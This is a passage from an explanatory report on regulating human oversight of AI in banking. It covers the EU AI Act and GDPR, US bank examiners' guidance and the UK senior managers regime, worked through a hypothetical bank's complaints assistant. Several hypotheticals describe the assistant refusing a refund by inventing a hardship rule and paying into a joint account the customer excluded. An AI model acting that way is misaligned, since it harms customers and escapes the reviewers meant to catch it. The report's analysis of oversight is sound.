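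The right applies even if a person made the final decision, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Since it depends on the high-risk classification, applicants probably can't use it before December 2027.

### Standards that are still in draft

The terms "effectively" and "necessary competence" are vague, and the EU intends harmonised standards to make such terms more precise for providers. Once the EU's Official Journal has published the reference of a harmonised standard, a system that conforms to the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create this presumption.

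The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for the standards in May 2023. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a second one in August 2025. According to the European Parliament's research service, only one standard, on quality management for providers, had appeared by October 2026. To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on a draft if its consultation goes well, and to deal with any remaining comments in the next version.

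A draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was open for public comment in Germany from 7 August to 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists it alongside companion drafts on logging and transparency. prEN 18229-3 contains both requirements and guidance, but DIN describes it as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it may not specify how many cases a bank officer can properly review in an hour.

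Access to the drafting is also a concern, because the drafters may end up defining effective oversight, which legislators left open. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The Commission's guidelines are not final either. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026 and, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, promised to adopt the final version by the end of the year. It plans to issue separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems later.

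### When human involvement counts under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and it applies whether or not a system is listed in Annex III of the AI Act. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on the person's explicit consent or authorised by law. In the first two cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

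Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a decision falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR only if a human reviewer has the authority and competence to change it and considers all the relevant data. A bank therefore can't avoid the article by having an officer merely sign every refusal.

The Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay loans. An applicant whom a lender had refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and maintained that the lenders made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led lenders to refuse a consumer loan.

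The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in the applicant's protection, because the lender that made the decision would lack the information, and the agency that held it would deny having made a decision.

The judgment doesn't specify how often a lender must depart from the score, or how long an officer must spend on a case. If officers refuse 497 of the 500 applicants whom the credit assistant recommends refusing, the low override rate is as ambiguous as it was for refunds. But if the logs also show that officers rarely opened the accounts, the bank would struggle to argue that the officers made the decisions. Although SCHUFA was a separate company from the lender, the court's reasoning probably also applies to a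 bank that produces its own scores.

Article 22 could even apply to the complaints assistant. Refusing to refund a $48 fee probably doesn't affect most customers significantly, but refusing relief to someone who can't pay the rent might. The bank therefore can't assume that nobody needs to review its refusals just because the AI Act doesn't require it.

### Whether oversight legitimises bad systems

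In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. Green argues that requiring oversight can make matters worse, because an agency may use a reviewer to answer objections to a faulty algorithm that it would otherwise have had to repair or abandon. When the reviewer misses an error, the agency can blame the reviewer, who becomes the moral crumple zone that Darapaneni and colleagues describe. Green proposes that agencies produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and submit it to public review, before they adopt an algorithm.

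In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) extend this argument to language. By analogy with greenwashing, they use "humanwashing" to mean mentioning a human in the loop to make a system look safe without showing what the person achieves. They trace the phrase "human in the loop" to engineering, where an operator could receive information from a remote machine and send commands back to it. They argue that a loan officer who receives a recommendation is not in such a loop, and that the metaphor hides what matters: what the officer can see, when the officer can intervene, and whether the intervention has any effect.

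The paper by Teodorescu and colleagues is conceptual and offers no new data, but it cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with losses concentrated in decision tasks. Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person reduced performance. This is a problem for a bank that plans to keep the same officers while its assistant improves. Oversight may still be worthwhile, because average accuracy doesn't measure whether reviewers stop the rare errors that do the most damage. Teodorescu and colleagues also mention benefits other than accuracy, such as human dignity and the legitimacy of decisions.

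Under the GDPR, people can request their personal data whether or not a person was involved in a decision, so Wilson and colleagues are less convincing when they write that the right of access applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Only the additional right to information about the logic of a decision depends on automation, and the SCHUFA judgment makes it harder to avoid that right by using a nominal reviewer.

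Article 14 partly addresses both critiques. It regulates the system's design and the power to override it, so having a reviewer present is not enough to comply. A provider whose software has no way to reject a recommendation is in breach no matter how many officers monitor it. The Act also doesn't let oversight replace a sound system. High-risk systems must separately meet requirements for accuracy and data quality, for example, and Article 14 directs oversight particularly at the risks that remain. Article 26 requires deployers to provide training, authority and support, so a bank that gave an officer none of these would itself be in breach.

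This reply addresses the problem of reviewers who are there only for show, but not Green's claim that capable, properly authorised people still miss errors. Article 14 requires that overseers be *able* to override wrong recommendations, but does not set a minimum share that they must override. An authority could argue that officers who catch one error in five are not overseeing the system "effectively". It would need a measured catch rate to make that case, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires the bank to plant known errors and count how many its officers find.

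## How US bank examiners assess human oversight

In the United States, bank examiners, who inspect banks' controls for supervisory agencies, are the officials best placed to ask a bank how many errors its reviewers catch. If the hypothetical bank is a national bank, its supervisor is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) share the supervision of other banks with state agencies. For fifteen years, federal examiners judged banks' models against one detailed document, SR 11-7. The agencies withdrew it in April 2026, and in November the OCC gave its examiners a guide to generative AI and agents that covers human oversight but imposes no requirements on banks.

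### Model risk management under SR 11-7

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued SR 11-7 in April 2011. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces it to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had relied on models that underestimated how much losses would move together under stress, and no independent reviewer had challenged those models hard enough.

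SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. A credit scorecard, for example, uses an applicant's income and payment history to estimate the chance of default. SR 11-7 called for the bank to list the scorecard in a model inventory, along with the scorecard's purpose and limitations. Staff who had not built the scorecard and did not stand to gain from its use would validate it by examining its assumptions, data and results. After launch, the bank would monitor whether it still worked. If the scorecard gave 1,000 borrowers an average default risk of 4%, about 40 should default. If 70 did, the validators would have grounds to demand a correction.

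The principle behind these practices was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get changes made. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus rises with loan volume has the wrong incentives, however competent. Effective challenge also has a wider scope than human review of outputs, such as a clerk refusing a refund the model proposes, because a validator can ask whether the bank should use the model for refunds at all.

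A general-purpose LLM from a vendor fits this scheme badly. RiskTemplate (2026), a vendor's blog, points out that "models" meant credit scorecards and interest rate calculators when the agencies wrote SR 11-7. The bank's validators can't see an LLM's training data or weights, so they can't examine its assumptions in the same way. SR 11-7 covered vendors' products and let banks rely more on the vendor's documentation and their own analysis of outcomes. But an LLM's letter about a late fee contains no estimate that the bank can compare with later events, so someone first has to decide what counts as an error and grade a few hundred letters.

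The provider may change the model after the bank validates it, so a validation finished in March might not describe the system in use in May. LLMs also complicate the bank's model inventory. If the bank uses one LLM to answer complaints and to summarise board papers, it needs to validate each use separately, because good summaries are little evidence that the LLM will handle refunds correctly.

The American Banker article accepts that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models was slowing thoughtful deployment. Parts of SR 11-7 still transfer well, though. Independent staff can grade letters as easily as they can test a scorecard. Adding known errors to the complaints officers' queue is a kind of outcomes analysis that tests the model and its reviewers together.

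### The 2026 replacement and its gap

On 17 April 2026 the three federal agencies rescinded SR 11-7 and the OCC's matching bulletin. According to the technology consultancy Tyche Consulting, the replacement, OCC Bulletin 2026-13 (the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2), keeps the main concepts, including monitoring and outcomes analysis, but replaces detailed prescription with judgement about risk. The OCC (2026) expects the new guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets and says that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism".

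The new guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers the bank's scorecard but not its complaints assistant, whose behaviour is much harder to predict. The agencies said they would soon issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

The exclusion did not exempt banks from supervision. Even if fast progress makes definitive guidance impractical, banks still have to face the risks, as Stanley argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026). Examiners were already asking about them. By July, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising AI in every routine examination, as Tolomia reports in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (2026), relaying a Reuters story with three unnamed sources. Examiners wanted to know:

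- how the bank structures human review, and what technical limits it puts on a model's behaviour
- whether it has a kill switch, which staff can step in when a system fails, and what the documented backup plan is
- whether vendors and their subcontractors meet standards comparable to the bank's own, and how the bank would leave a compromised vendor
- whether AI tools draw on information that nobody authorised them to use.

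A good answer to the question about who can step in would name, for every hour the assistant can issue refunds, someone with both the authority to stop them and a login for the payment system. At the hypothetical bank, the head of complaints may have only the authority and an engineer only the login. Both may be off duty at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, when the assistant is still issuing refunds.

These conversations were mostly fact-finding. The agencies mandated no particular practice, and examiners adapted the tools they had for model risk, vendors and consumer protection. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), Harker argues that existing tools can help examiners make sure AI systems operate safely. State supervisors went further in September, when their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use. State agencies supervise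 about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

### Sixteen components in the OCC's framework

The federal gap lasted until 4 November 2026, when the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) gives examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of "SI", the government's new name for AI, including in ordinary business such as payments, credit decisions and customer service. The OCC describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance deals with other models. It has sixteen components under six pillars, and two of the components appear under two pillars each.

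| Pillar | What it concerns | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | The consequences of an unfit output or action | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | Preventing unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions | Cybersecurity; compliance; privacy; data governance; model risk management; human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls |
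| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for its use | Governance and accountability; human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | Detecting, containing and recovering from failures | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls keep working | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

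*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the OCC makes the usual distinction between human-in-the-loop approval beforehand and human-on-the-loop monitoring. The person monitoring must have "authority and practical ability to intervene", which excludes some arrangements that look like oversight. For example, a supervisor whose dashboard updates once an hour can't stop refunds that settle in seconds, even with the authority to do so. Reading a sample of letters after they have been sent fits neither definition, so an examiner would probably consider it under performance monitoring.

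The level of human involvement may depend on a use's potential consequences, autonomy, reversibility and volume, among other factors. Before launch, the bank may document what the assistant is for, which actions it could take, and when a person has to suspend it or review its work. Senior management may name accountable executives and an owner for each use. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm.

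The model risk management component addresses the trouble banks had with SR 11-7. It suggests adapting how often and how independently systems are validated when their answers vary or a vendor updates them continuously. The operational resilience component also covers outside agents that use the bank's channels, such as a customer's AI assistant filing complaints.

The framework uses "may" and "could" throughout. Even its overarching principle is that the intensity of a bank's controls "could increase" with the consequences of an agent's failure or misuse. The OCC discloses that it prepared the document with the help of AI, and that the content "has been reviewed, edited, and approved by a human". The disclosure omits who the reviewer was and what they checked, which is the same gap in records of human review that Chaturvedi and colleagues found in research papers.

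### Putting the complaints assistant in a risk tier

The framework includes illustrative definitions of risk tiers and an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into them. The classification may depend on the potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and "transfer of agency", or how far the system acts in a person's place. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

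By this reasoning, the complaints assistant shouldn't have a single rating. The table applies the OCC's factors to the assistant's three kinds of case. The tiers are hypothetical and don't come from the OCC.

| | Letter only | Refund up to $1,000 | Refund above $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases a day | 1,700 | 280 | 20 |
| Consequence of an error | Usually small, but a letter can mislead a customer about a debt or a legal right | Small in one case, larger if a fault repeats | Large in one case |
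| Autonomy, without a reviewer | Writes and sends | Writes, sends and pays | Writes, sends and pays |
| Reversibility | A second letter can correct the first, if someone notices | The bank must recover the money | The same, with more at stake |
| Tier | Low, with exceptions | Medium | High |

Volume cuts both ways. It makes individual review expensive, and it also lets a single fault reach many customers before anyone notices.

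When human oversight counts toward the classification, the bank can add an approval step, argue that refunds now belong in a lower tier, and then use that tier to justify testing the step less often. An approval step that exists mainly on paper would lower the rating as much as a real one. Similarly, a nominal reviewer can help a system avoid the EU's high-risk category. The bank can prevent this by rating each use as if it had no reviewer, as the autonomy row does, before choosing the oversight.

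### How many reviewers the bank needs

The earlier estimate of three minutes a case allows for little more than reading the assistant's proposal. Six minutes is more realistic if the officer also opens the customer's letter and the account entries and writes down a reason. Suppose each officer can do six hours of attentive review a day. The number of officers is then

officers = cases × 6 minutes ÷ 60 ÷ 6 hours, rounded up.

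| Design | Cases reviewed a day | Hours | Officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | 2,000 | 200 | 34 |
| All refunds and 5% of the letter-only cases | 300 + 85 = 385 | 38.5 | 7 |

The second design needs 27 fewer people and still has an officer approve every payment. It is more cautious than approving only the 20 large refunds and monitoring the rest. Its remaining risk is in the 1,615 letters a day that nobody reads.

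If 1% of the 1,700 letters contain a serious error, there are 17 such letters a day. Officers who catch 80% of the errors in the letters they read would find an average of 0.7 a day in the sample, and about 16 customers would get a wrong letter without anyone at the bank knowing. If the same officers read every letter, they would miss three or four of the 17. Full review would therefore catch about 13 more errors a day but take an extra 161.5 hours of work. At the earlier price of $5 a review, catching each additional error would cost about $625, compared with an assumed loss of $200 from letting one through, so sampling is the better design on average.

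Averages can hide rare errors that do a lot of harm. Suppose a fault in the assistant sends one recently bereaved customer a day a wrong demand for repayment, and each of these letters has a 5% chance of being sampled. After 20 working days, 20 families have received one, and there is still a 36% chance that no officer has seen any of them. The bank should review every letter to a recently bereaved customer instead of sampling them. If there are 40 a day, this takes four hours a day and requires an eighth officer.

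Seven officers also leave little slack. They supply 42 hours of review a day, so if one is ill, the remaining 36 hours are 2.5 short. Either 25 cases wait until the next day or the officers work faster. Unless the bank has decided beforehand that refunds will wait, the officers will probably work faster, and nobody will see this in the approval records without checking the times.

### Control objectives written for the financial sector

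A bank that wants more detail than the OCC provides can use the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework. The Treasury released it in February 2026 to help institutions "embed accountability, transparency, and resilience" in decisions about deploying AI (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*). More than 100 financial institutions and other bodies took part, and the Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial firms and trade associations, publishes the framework. It is voluntary (Braswell, 2026, *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*).

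The framework extends NIST's AI Risk Management Framework with 230 control objectives. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) lists 81 under Govern, 47 under Map, 59 under Measure and 43 under Manage. KPMG contributed to the framework and sells services based on it. For each objective, a reference guide gives five example controls and four examples of evidence that they work. A small bank would struggle to read the resulting 1,150 controls and 920 examples of evidence.

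The financial framework keeps NIST's subcategories and usually puts three to five objectives under each, so a bank would look for oversight under MAP 3.5 and for reviewers' roles under GOVERN 3.2. For human oversight, this structure improves on NIST's Generative AI Profile, which has no suggested actions for MAP 3.5.

Under Govern 1.1.3, the organisation implements procedures, including audits and impact assessments, to validate that its AI systems comply with the law. For the complaints assistant, an audit might compare a sample of refusals with the bank's legal duties to investigate disputed payments. Govern 6.1.1 sets criteria for selecting outside AI technology, and Manage 3.1.5 extends monitoring to vendors and their contracts. Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* reports that many controls correspond to specific assignments of ownership and to evidence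 that should withstand an audit. KPMG is more cautious and calls the examples illustrative.

A bank can adopt the 230 objectives gradually, based on a questionnaire that places it in one of four stages of AI adoption. The lowest stage, Initial, has 21 objectives, and only the highest, Embedded, has all 230. This would spare a community bank a lot of paperwork, but the questionnaire rates the whole organisation, whereas the OCC's tiers rate each use. A bank with one agent that pays refunds and almost no other AI could be placed in a middle stage and postpone objectives that are necessary for that agent.

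The framework also dated quickly because it cites SR 11-7, which the agencies rescinded two months later. Its use is voluntary, but it may still have some force because Lowenstein Sandler expects state regulators to look to such guidance for emerging best practice. The trade magazine article *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026) presents it as helpful to banks and says the Treasury plans six such resources in all.

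### What an examiner can insist on

The OCC's framework creates no enforceable standards. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The framework is therefore weaker than an ordinary supervisory expectation.

Examiners also have less room to criticise banks than before. Their usual formal tool is a "matter requiring attention", a notice that a bank has to correct a problem. Under a rule that the OCC and FDIC issued in August 2026, examiners may send one only for an actual violation of banking law or regulation, or for imprudent conduct that has caused or could cause material financial harm, according to Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026). The rule took effect on 2 November, two days before the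 OCC published its AI framework. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine Unsafe or Unsound Practices*.

For lesser weaknesses, examiners can make an informal "supervisory observation". The bank need not act on it, and examiners may not formally track whether it does, according to Arnold & Porter's *OCC and FDIC Overhaul Bank Supervision MRAs and Enforcement Framework* (2026). The OCC's regulations, which CustomsMobile reproduces, bar examiners from issuing a matter requiring attention for "non-compliance" with guidance, though examiners may cite guidance as an example of sound practice.

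Suppose an examiner finds that the complaints officers stop only one wrong refund in five. If three of the 300 daily refunds are wrong and each costs the bank $200, the bank would lose about $150,000 over 250 working days even with no review. That loss is hardly material to a bank with $30 billion in assets, so the examiner could probably make only an observation. But if the assistant's letters break the law, for example by wrongly telling customers that the bank won't investigate an unauthorised transfer, the examiner can act on the violation, and the bank's poor review helps explain it. The OCC may also escalate to enforcement against a large or complex bank for practices that would not bring the same response against a community bank, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency*.

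Guidance can have more force in practice than on paper. According to the American Banker article, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule despite being labeled guidance. Banks built whole departments around it because examiners used it to assess them. Some banks will no doubt treat the November framework as a checklist too, since it shows what an examiner may ask. But a bank that doesn't has much less to fear than it would have had in 2015.

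### Who answers for an agent

The banks' case for flexibility is fairly strong. The American Bankers Association welcomed the April guidance, saying it made room for responsible innovation, and the trouble with SR 11-7 shows what can happen when examiners apply detailed rules to a technology the drafters never saw. A rule from early 2025 might have required a person to approve every AI output, which would take 34 officers at the hypothetical bank and bring little benefit for most letters. The OCC plans to update its framework regularly, and it can revise a guide for examiners far more easily than a regulation.

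The main criticism concerns responsibility. Under SR 11-7, each model had a named owner and an independent validator. The American Banker article argues that this arrangement breaks down when several agents work in one process, each taking the previous one's output as input, and that the April guidance does not address who governs the consequences. It asks whether a bank could name the individual accountable for every agent in its critical processes without first making a phone call. It also cites a Deloitte report in which nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature way of governing them.

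The problem would arise at the bank if it split its assistant into three agents, one to read the complaint, one to decide whether the customer is eligible for a refund and one to issue it. Suppose each agent is right 98% of the time, their errors are independent and any error spoils the result. The whole process is right in 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 94%, of cases. Each agent's owner can truthfully report a 2% error rate, but nobody is responsible for the error rate of about 6% that customers experience.

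The November framework came after this criticism and addresses part of it. Its "use-case owners" would be responsible for refunds as a whole, which is the right scope, and it gives examiners a reason to ask for their names. But a bank "may" identify such owners and doesn't have to. The arguments for flexibility don't really support making this optional. The number of letters to sample depends on the bank and the technology, but a community bank with one agent can name the person responsible for it as easily as a large bank can, and the name won't go out of date when the model changes.

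If a US bank examiner asks who is accountable for the refunds and the bank names a committee, the examiner can currently make an observation, but the bank is free to ignore it. In UK financial firms, by contrast, individual senior managers are personally responsible for the areas they run.

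## Named senior managers and AI in UK financial firms

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered UK banks since March 2016, makes individual executives answerable to two regulators. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat their customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. If a regulator asks who is accountable for the refunds, the bank has to name a person rather than a committee. Parliament created the regime after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators had struggled to penalise senior bankers who said that a decision was collective or that nobody had told them about a problem. The regime closely fits Bovens's definition of accountability, since a named person has to explain their conduct to an outside body that can fine them.

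### From a statement of responsibilities to a fine

Senior managers need a regulator's approval before they take up their posts. With each application, the bank submits a statement of responsibilities setting out what that person will manage. At the hypothetical bank, the chief operating officer's statement might include complaints handling. The bank also keeps a map that shows how the statements fit together. A large bank must ensure that every part of its business has a senior manager with overall responsibility for it.

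Senior managers must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business and keep it within the rules. They can delegate, but they have to choose someone suitable and oversee the work. The chief operating officer can leave refunds to the head of complaints but still has to check how they are handled.

If something goes wrong, section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 allows the FCA to act against the manager if it can show that:

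- the bank broke a regulatory requirement
- the manager was responsible at the time for managing the activity in which the breach occurred
- the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but it moved the burden to the regulator in 2016, before that rule took effect. Under the FCA's enforcement policy, the test is what a competent manager would have done in that role at that time, without hindsight. A manager who fails it may face a fine, public censure or restrictions on their work, and can take the case to an independent tribunal. The regulator can also act against a manager who personally broke one of its conduct rules, without having to prove a breach by the bank.

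### How the regime covers a language model

FCA rules require a firm to investigate complaints "competently, diligently and impartially", and the Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires it to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. If a bank's AI assistant refuses a refund because of a hardship rule it invented, the bank has probably broken the complaints rule, just as it would have if a clerk had invented the hardship rule. The senior manager responsible for complaints then has to explain what they did to prevent this.

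According to WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), the FCA considers that AI does not reduce senior managers' accountability and that responsibility stays within the regime even when a firm outsources the system.

Under its 2023 policy on model risk, the PRA also expects one senior manager to have overall responsibility for the framework for managing that risk at any bank that uses its own models to calculate how much capital it needs. Unlike the definition in SR 11-7, the PRA's definition of a model covers qualitative output, which can include a letter about a late fee.

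Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI* reports that the FCA consulted on whether firms should have to allocate a prescribed responsibility for AI to a senior manager, or whether managers needed guidance on reasonable steps. Most respondents did not think a new prescribed responsibility would help. Such a responsibility could even have weakened accountability for the complaints assistant, because if the head of technology held it, the executive in charge of complaints might have treated a wrong refund as a technology problem.

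### What the FCA published in October 2026

The FCA's *AI in financial services*, published on 19 October 2026, gives examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision, its contacts with industry and its AI Lab. The lab's schemes include AI Live Testing, in which firms test systems while in contact with the regulator (Kennedys, *Deploying AI in financial services in the UK*).

The guidance came after the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended in January that the FCA issue comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which reproduces a report by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The committee wanted to know how existing consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance the FCA expects from senior managers. The guidance concentrates on three areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance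 and accountability, and operational resilience.

The FCA warns about "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). The hypothetical bank would be overreliant if its only evidence of the assistant's accuracy came from the vendor, or if none of its staff could process refunds by hand when the vendor's service failed.

A month earlier, the FCA had reported some concrete oversight practices in its findings on how firms use the most capable models for cybersecurity. Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a legal blog, lists restrictions on what a model may do, human sign-off before riskier actions, and safeguards on who and what can reach sensitive systems and data. Some firms start with a few targeted uses to find out whether they are ready for more. The FCA also found that senior leaders may need a clearer view of how these models affect the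 firm's known weaknesses, repairs and dependence on suppliers. The bank could easily apply the same safeguards to complaints, and could likewise start with one type of fee.

WilmerHale reports that the FCA treats data quality as a matter of conduct, which makes managers responsible for it instead of leaving it to technical staff. Firms should understand where training data came from, what its limitations are and whether the model's performance is drifting as conditions change. Kennedys advises firms to be able to show who owns each process that uses AI.

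A single policy for all AI is unlikely to be enough. Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone, quoted in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, argues that governance has to distinguish between uses and apply suitable controls to each. For the assistant, that means having separate controls for letters and payments.

These examples are not binding, but the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), writing before they appeared, expected them to influence supervisors' questions and become a reference point for boards and compliance teams. LawFuel tells firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers warned that supervision and enforcement would follow after the FCA detected failings at more than 200 companies.

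### Accountability before human review

In May 2026, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) questioned the use of human-in-the-loop review to govern AI and suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). The FSB brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the world's largest economies.

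The hypothetical bank's figures partly support this order of priorities. A rule that a person must approve every case would require 34 officers, and if they caught only one error in five, the bank would comply at great expense and still miss most of the errors. A manager who answers for the result can choose a different mix of controls, such as a payment limit in the software and officer review of all refunds and a sample of the letters. They can also change the mix when the assistant or the officers do worse than expected.

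Accountability mostly takes effect after the harm is done. A fine two years later doesn't return a customer's money, while an attentive officer could have stopped the payment. Managers may also pay for human review mainly to protect themselves, because an approval log looks like evidence of reasonable steps even if approval fatigue has made the approvals worthless. Putting accountability first therefore works only if the regulator asks managers how many errors their reviewers catch.

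The FSB has since issued its own guidance. In *Full recourse*, Panda and Basu (2026) respond to it by advising bank executives on introducing agents. They write in their subtitle that accountability for AI "never leaves your balance sheet", meaning that a bank that hands work to an agent still bears the losses. The FSB's recommendations bind banks only if a national authority such as the PRA turns them into rules.

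### Who answers for one wrong refund

Suppose the hypothetical bank runs its complaints assistant in the UK, with the same limits in pounds. A customer writes that the bank has overcharged her by £1,200. She adds that she has left her partner and that the bank must not pay anything into their joint account. The assistant accepts the complaint and proposes a £1,200 refund to the joint account. The software confirms that the amount matches the disputed charges and that the account is hers. A complaints officer approves the payment after forty seconds without opening her letter, and her former partner withdraws the money.

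The vendor had updated the model in June. The manager who runs the assistant repeated the bank's usual tests, but none of the test letters asked for payment to a different account. In July, internal audit planted 40 errors in the officers' queue, and the officers caught eight. The chief operating officer received that result. The wrong refund went out in October.

| Who | Part in the error | Records that would help to show reasonable care |
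|---|---|---|
| Complaints officer | Approved the payment without reading the letter | Documents opened and time spent; the day's caseload; any earlier complaint about lack of time |
| Manager who runs the assistant | Did not test for payment instructions | Test results from before launch and after each update; a list of known gaps; dated reports to the chief operating officer |
| Chief operating officer | Knew in July that officers missed most errors | Statement of responsibilities; conditions set when approving the assistant; the July result, the decision that followed and the money spent |
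| Model vendor | Changed the model | Notice of the update; its own test results; the contract's terms on changes and incidents |

The FCA's basic conduct rules require the officer to act with due skill, care and diligence. Deciding a case in forty seconds without reading the letter looks careless. But if the record shows 150 cases that day, the officer could hardly have read every letter, and the failure lies mainly with whoever set the caseload. The same rules apply to the manager who runs the assistant. That manager's best defence would be a written warning that the tests did not cover payment instructions, provided it reached someone who could act on it.

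The model's vendor is usually outside the senior managers regime, so the FCA can't require it to name a senior manager for the model. Its obligations to the bank come from their contract. The Treasury can designate a supplier as critical to the financial system, which brings it under the regulators' direct oversight, but this power is meant for suppliers whose failure could threaten the system, not for individual errors such as a misdirected refund.

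Any case against the chief operating officer depends on the three parts of section 66A. On the first part, the bank probably broke the complaints rule, because nobody investigated the complaint competently. One such mistake would normally lead to compensation or an ombudsman case, not enforcement. But if an audit found the same fault in 60 payments since June, the FCA would have reason to examine the bank's controls. The second part is easy to prove because the statement of responsibilities covers complaints.

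The third part depends on what the chief operating officer did after July. Suppose they halved the officers' caseload, had the payment system hide the approve button until the officer opened the customer's letter, and ordered another test in September, in which officers caught 33 of 40. The October error would still be a failure of the bank, but the FCA would struggle to show that the manager hadn't taken reasonable steps. The FCA's case is much stronger if the minutes of the July meeting record only that the committee "noted" the result.

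Responsibilities can also overlap. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, asks what happens to a senior manager who approved a tool but wasn't responsible for its later performance, or to a senior manager elsewhere in the business who understood the technology better. The law covers anyone responsible for managing *any* of the activities in which the breach occurred, so a chief information officer who oversees model updates could be liable alongside the chief operating officer. Each would be judged on whether they took the steps reasonable for their own role. The bank would be wise to agree in advance which of them decides whether refunds continue after an update.

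### What a manager can do about a vendor's model

Managers have a personal reason to pay for good controls, especially since FCA rules prohibit a firm from paying an employee's fine. But a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA shows that naming an accountable person is easier than making sure the firm understands its AI. Of the firms using AI, 84% had someone accountable for their AI framework, but 46% had only a partial understanding of the AI they used. Latham & Watkins' *Regulators Publish Third UK Financial Services Artificial Intelligence Survey* highlights the second finding. The figures are two years old and are firms' own assessments.

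Firms have objected that holding managers accountable for AI they do not fully understand is unduly burdensome, according to HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026). The FCA replies that managers can reasonably be expected to have some understanding. The disagreement is partly about what a manager has to understand. The chief operating officer can't know why a model with billions of parameters chose the joint account, and the vendor can't know with much confidence either. But the chief operating officer can know that the assistant sometimes ignores payment instructions, how often officers notice, and how to stop the refunds. The PRA's and FCA's rules give managers much more reason to ask for those three facts than to study the model's weights.

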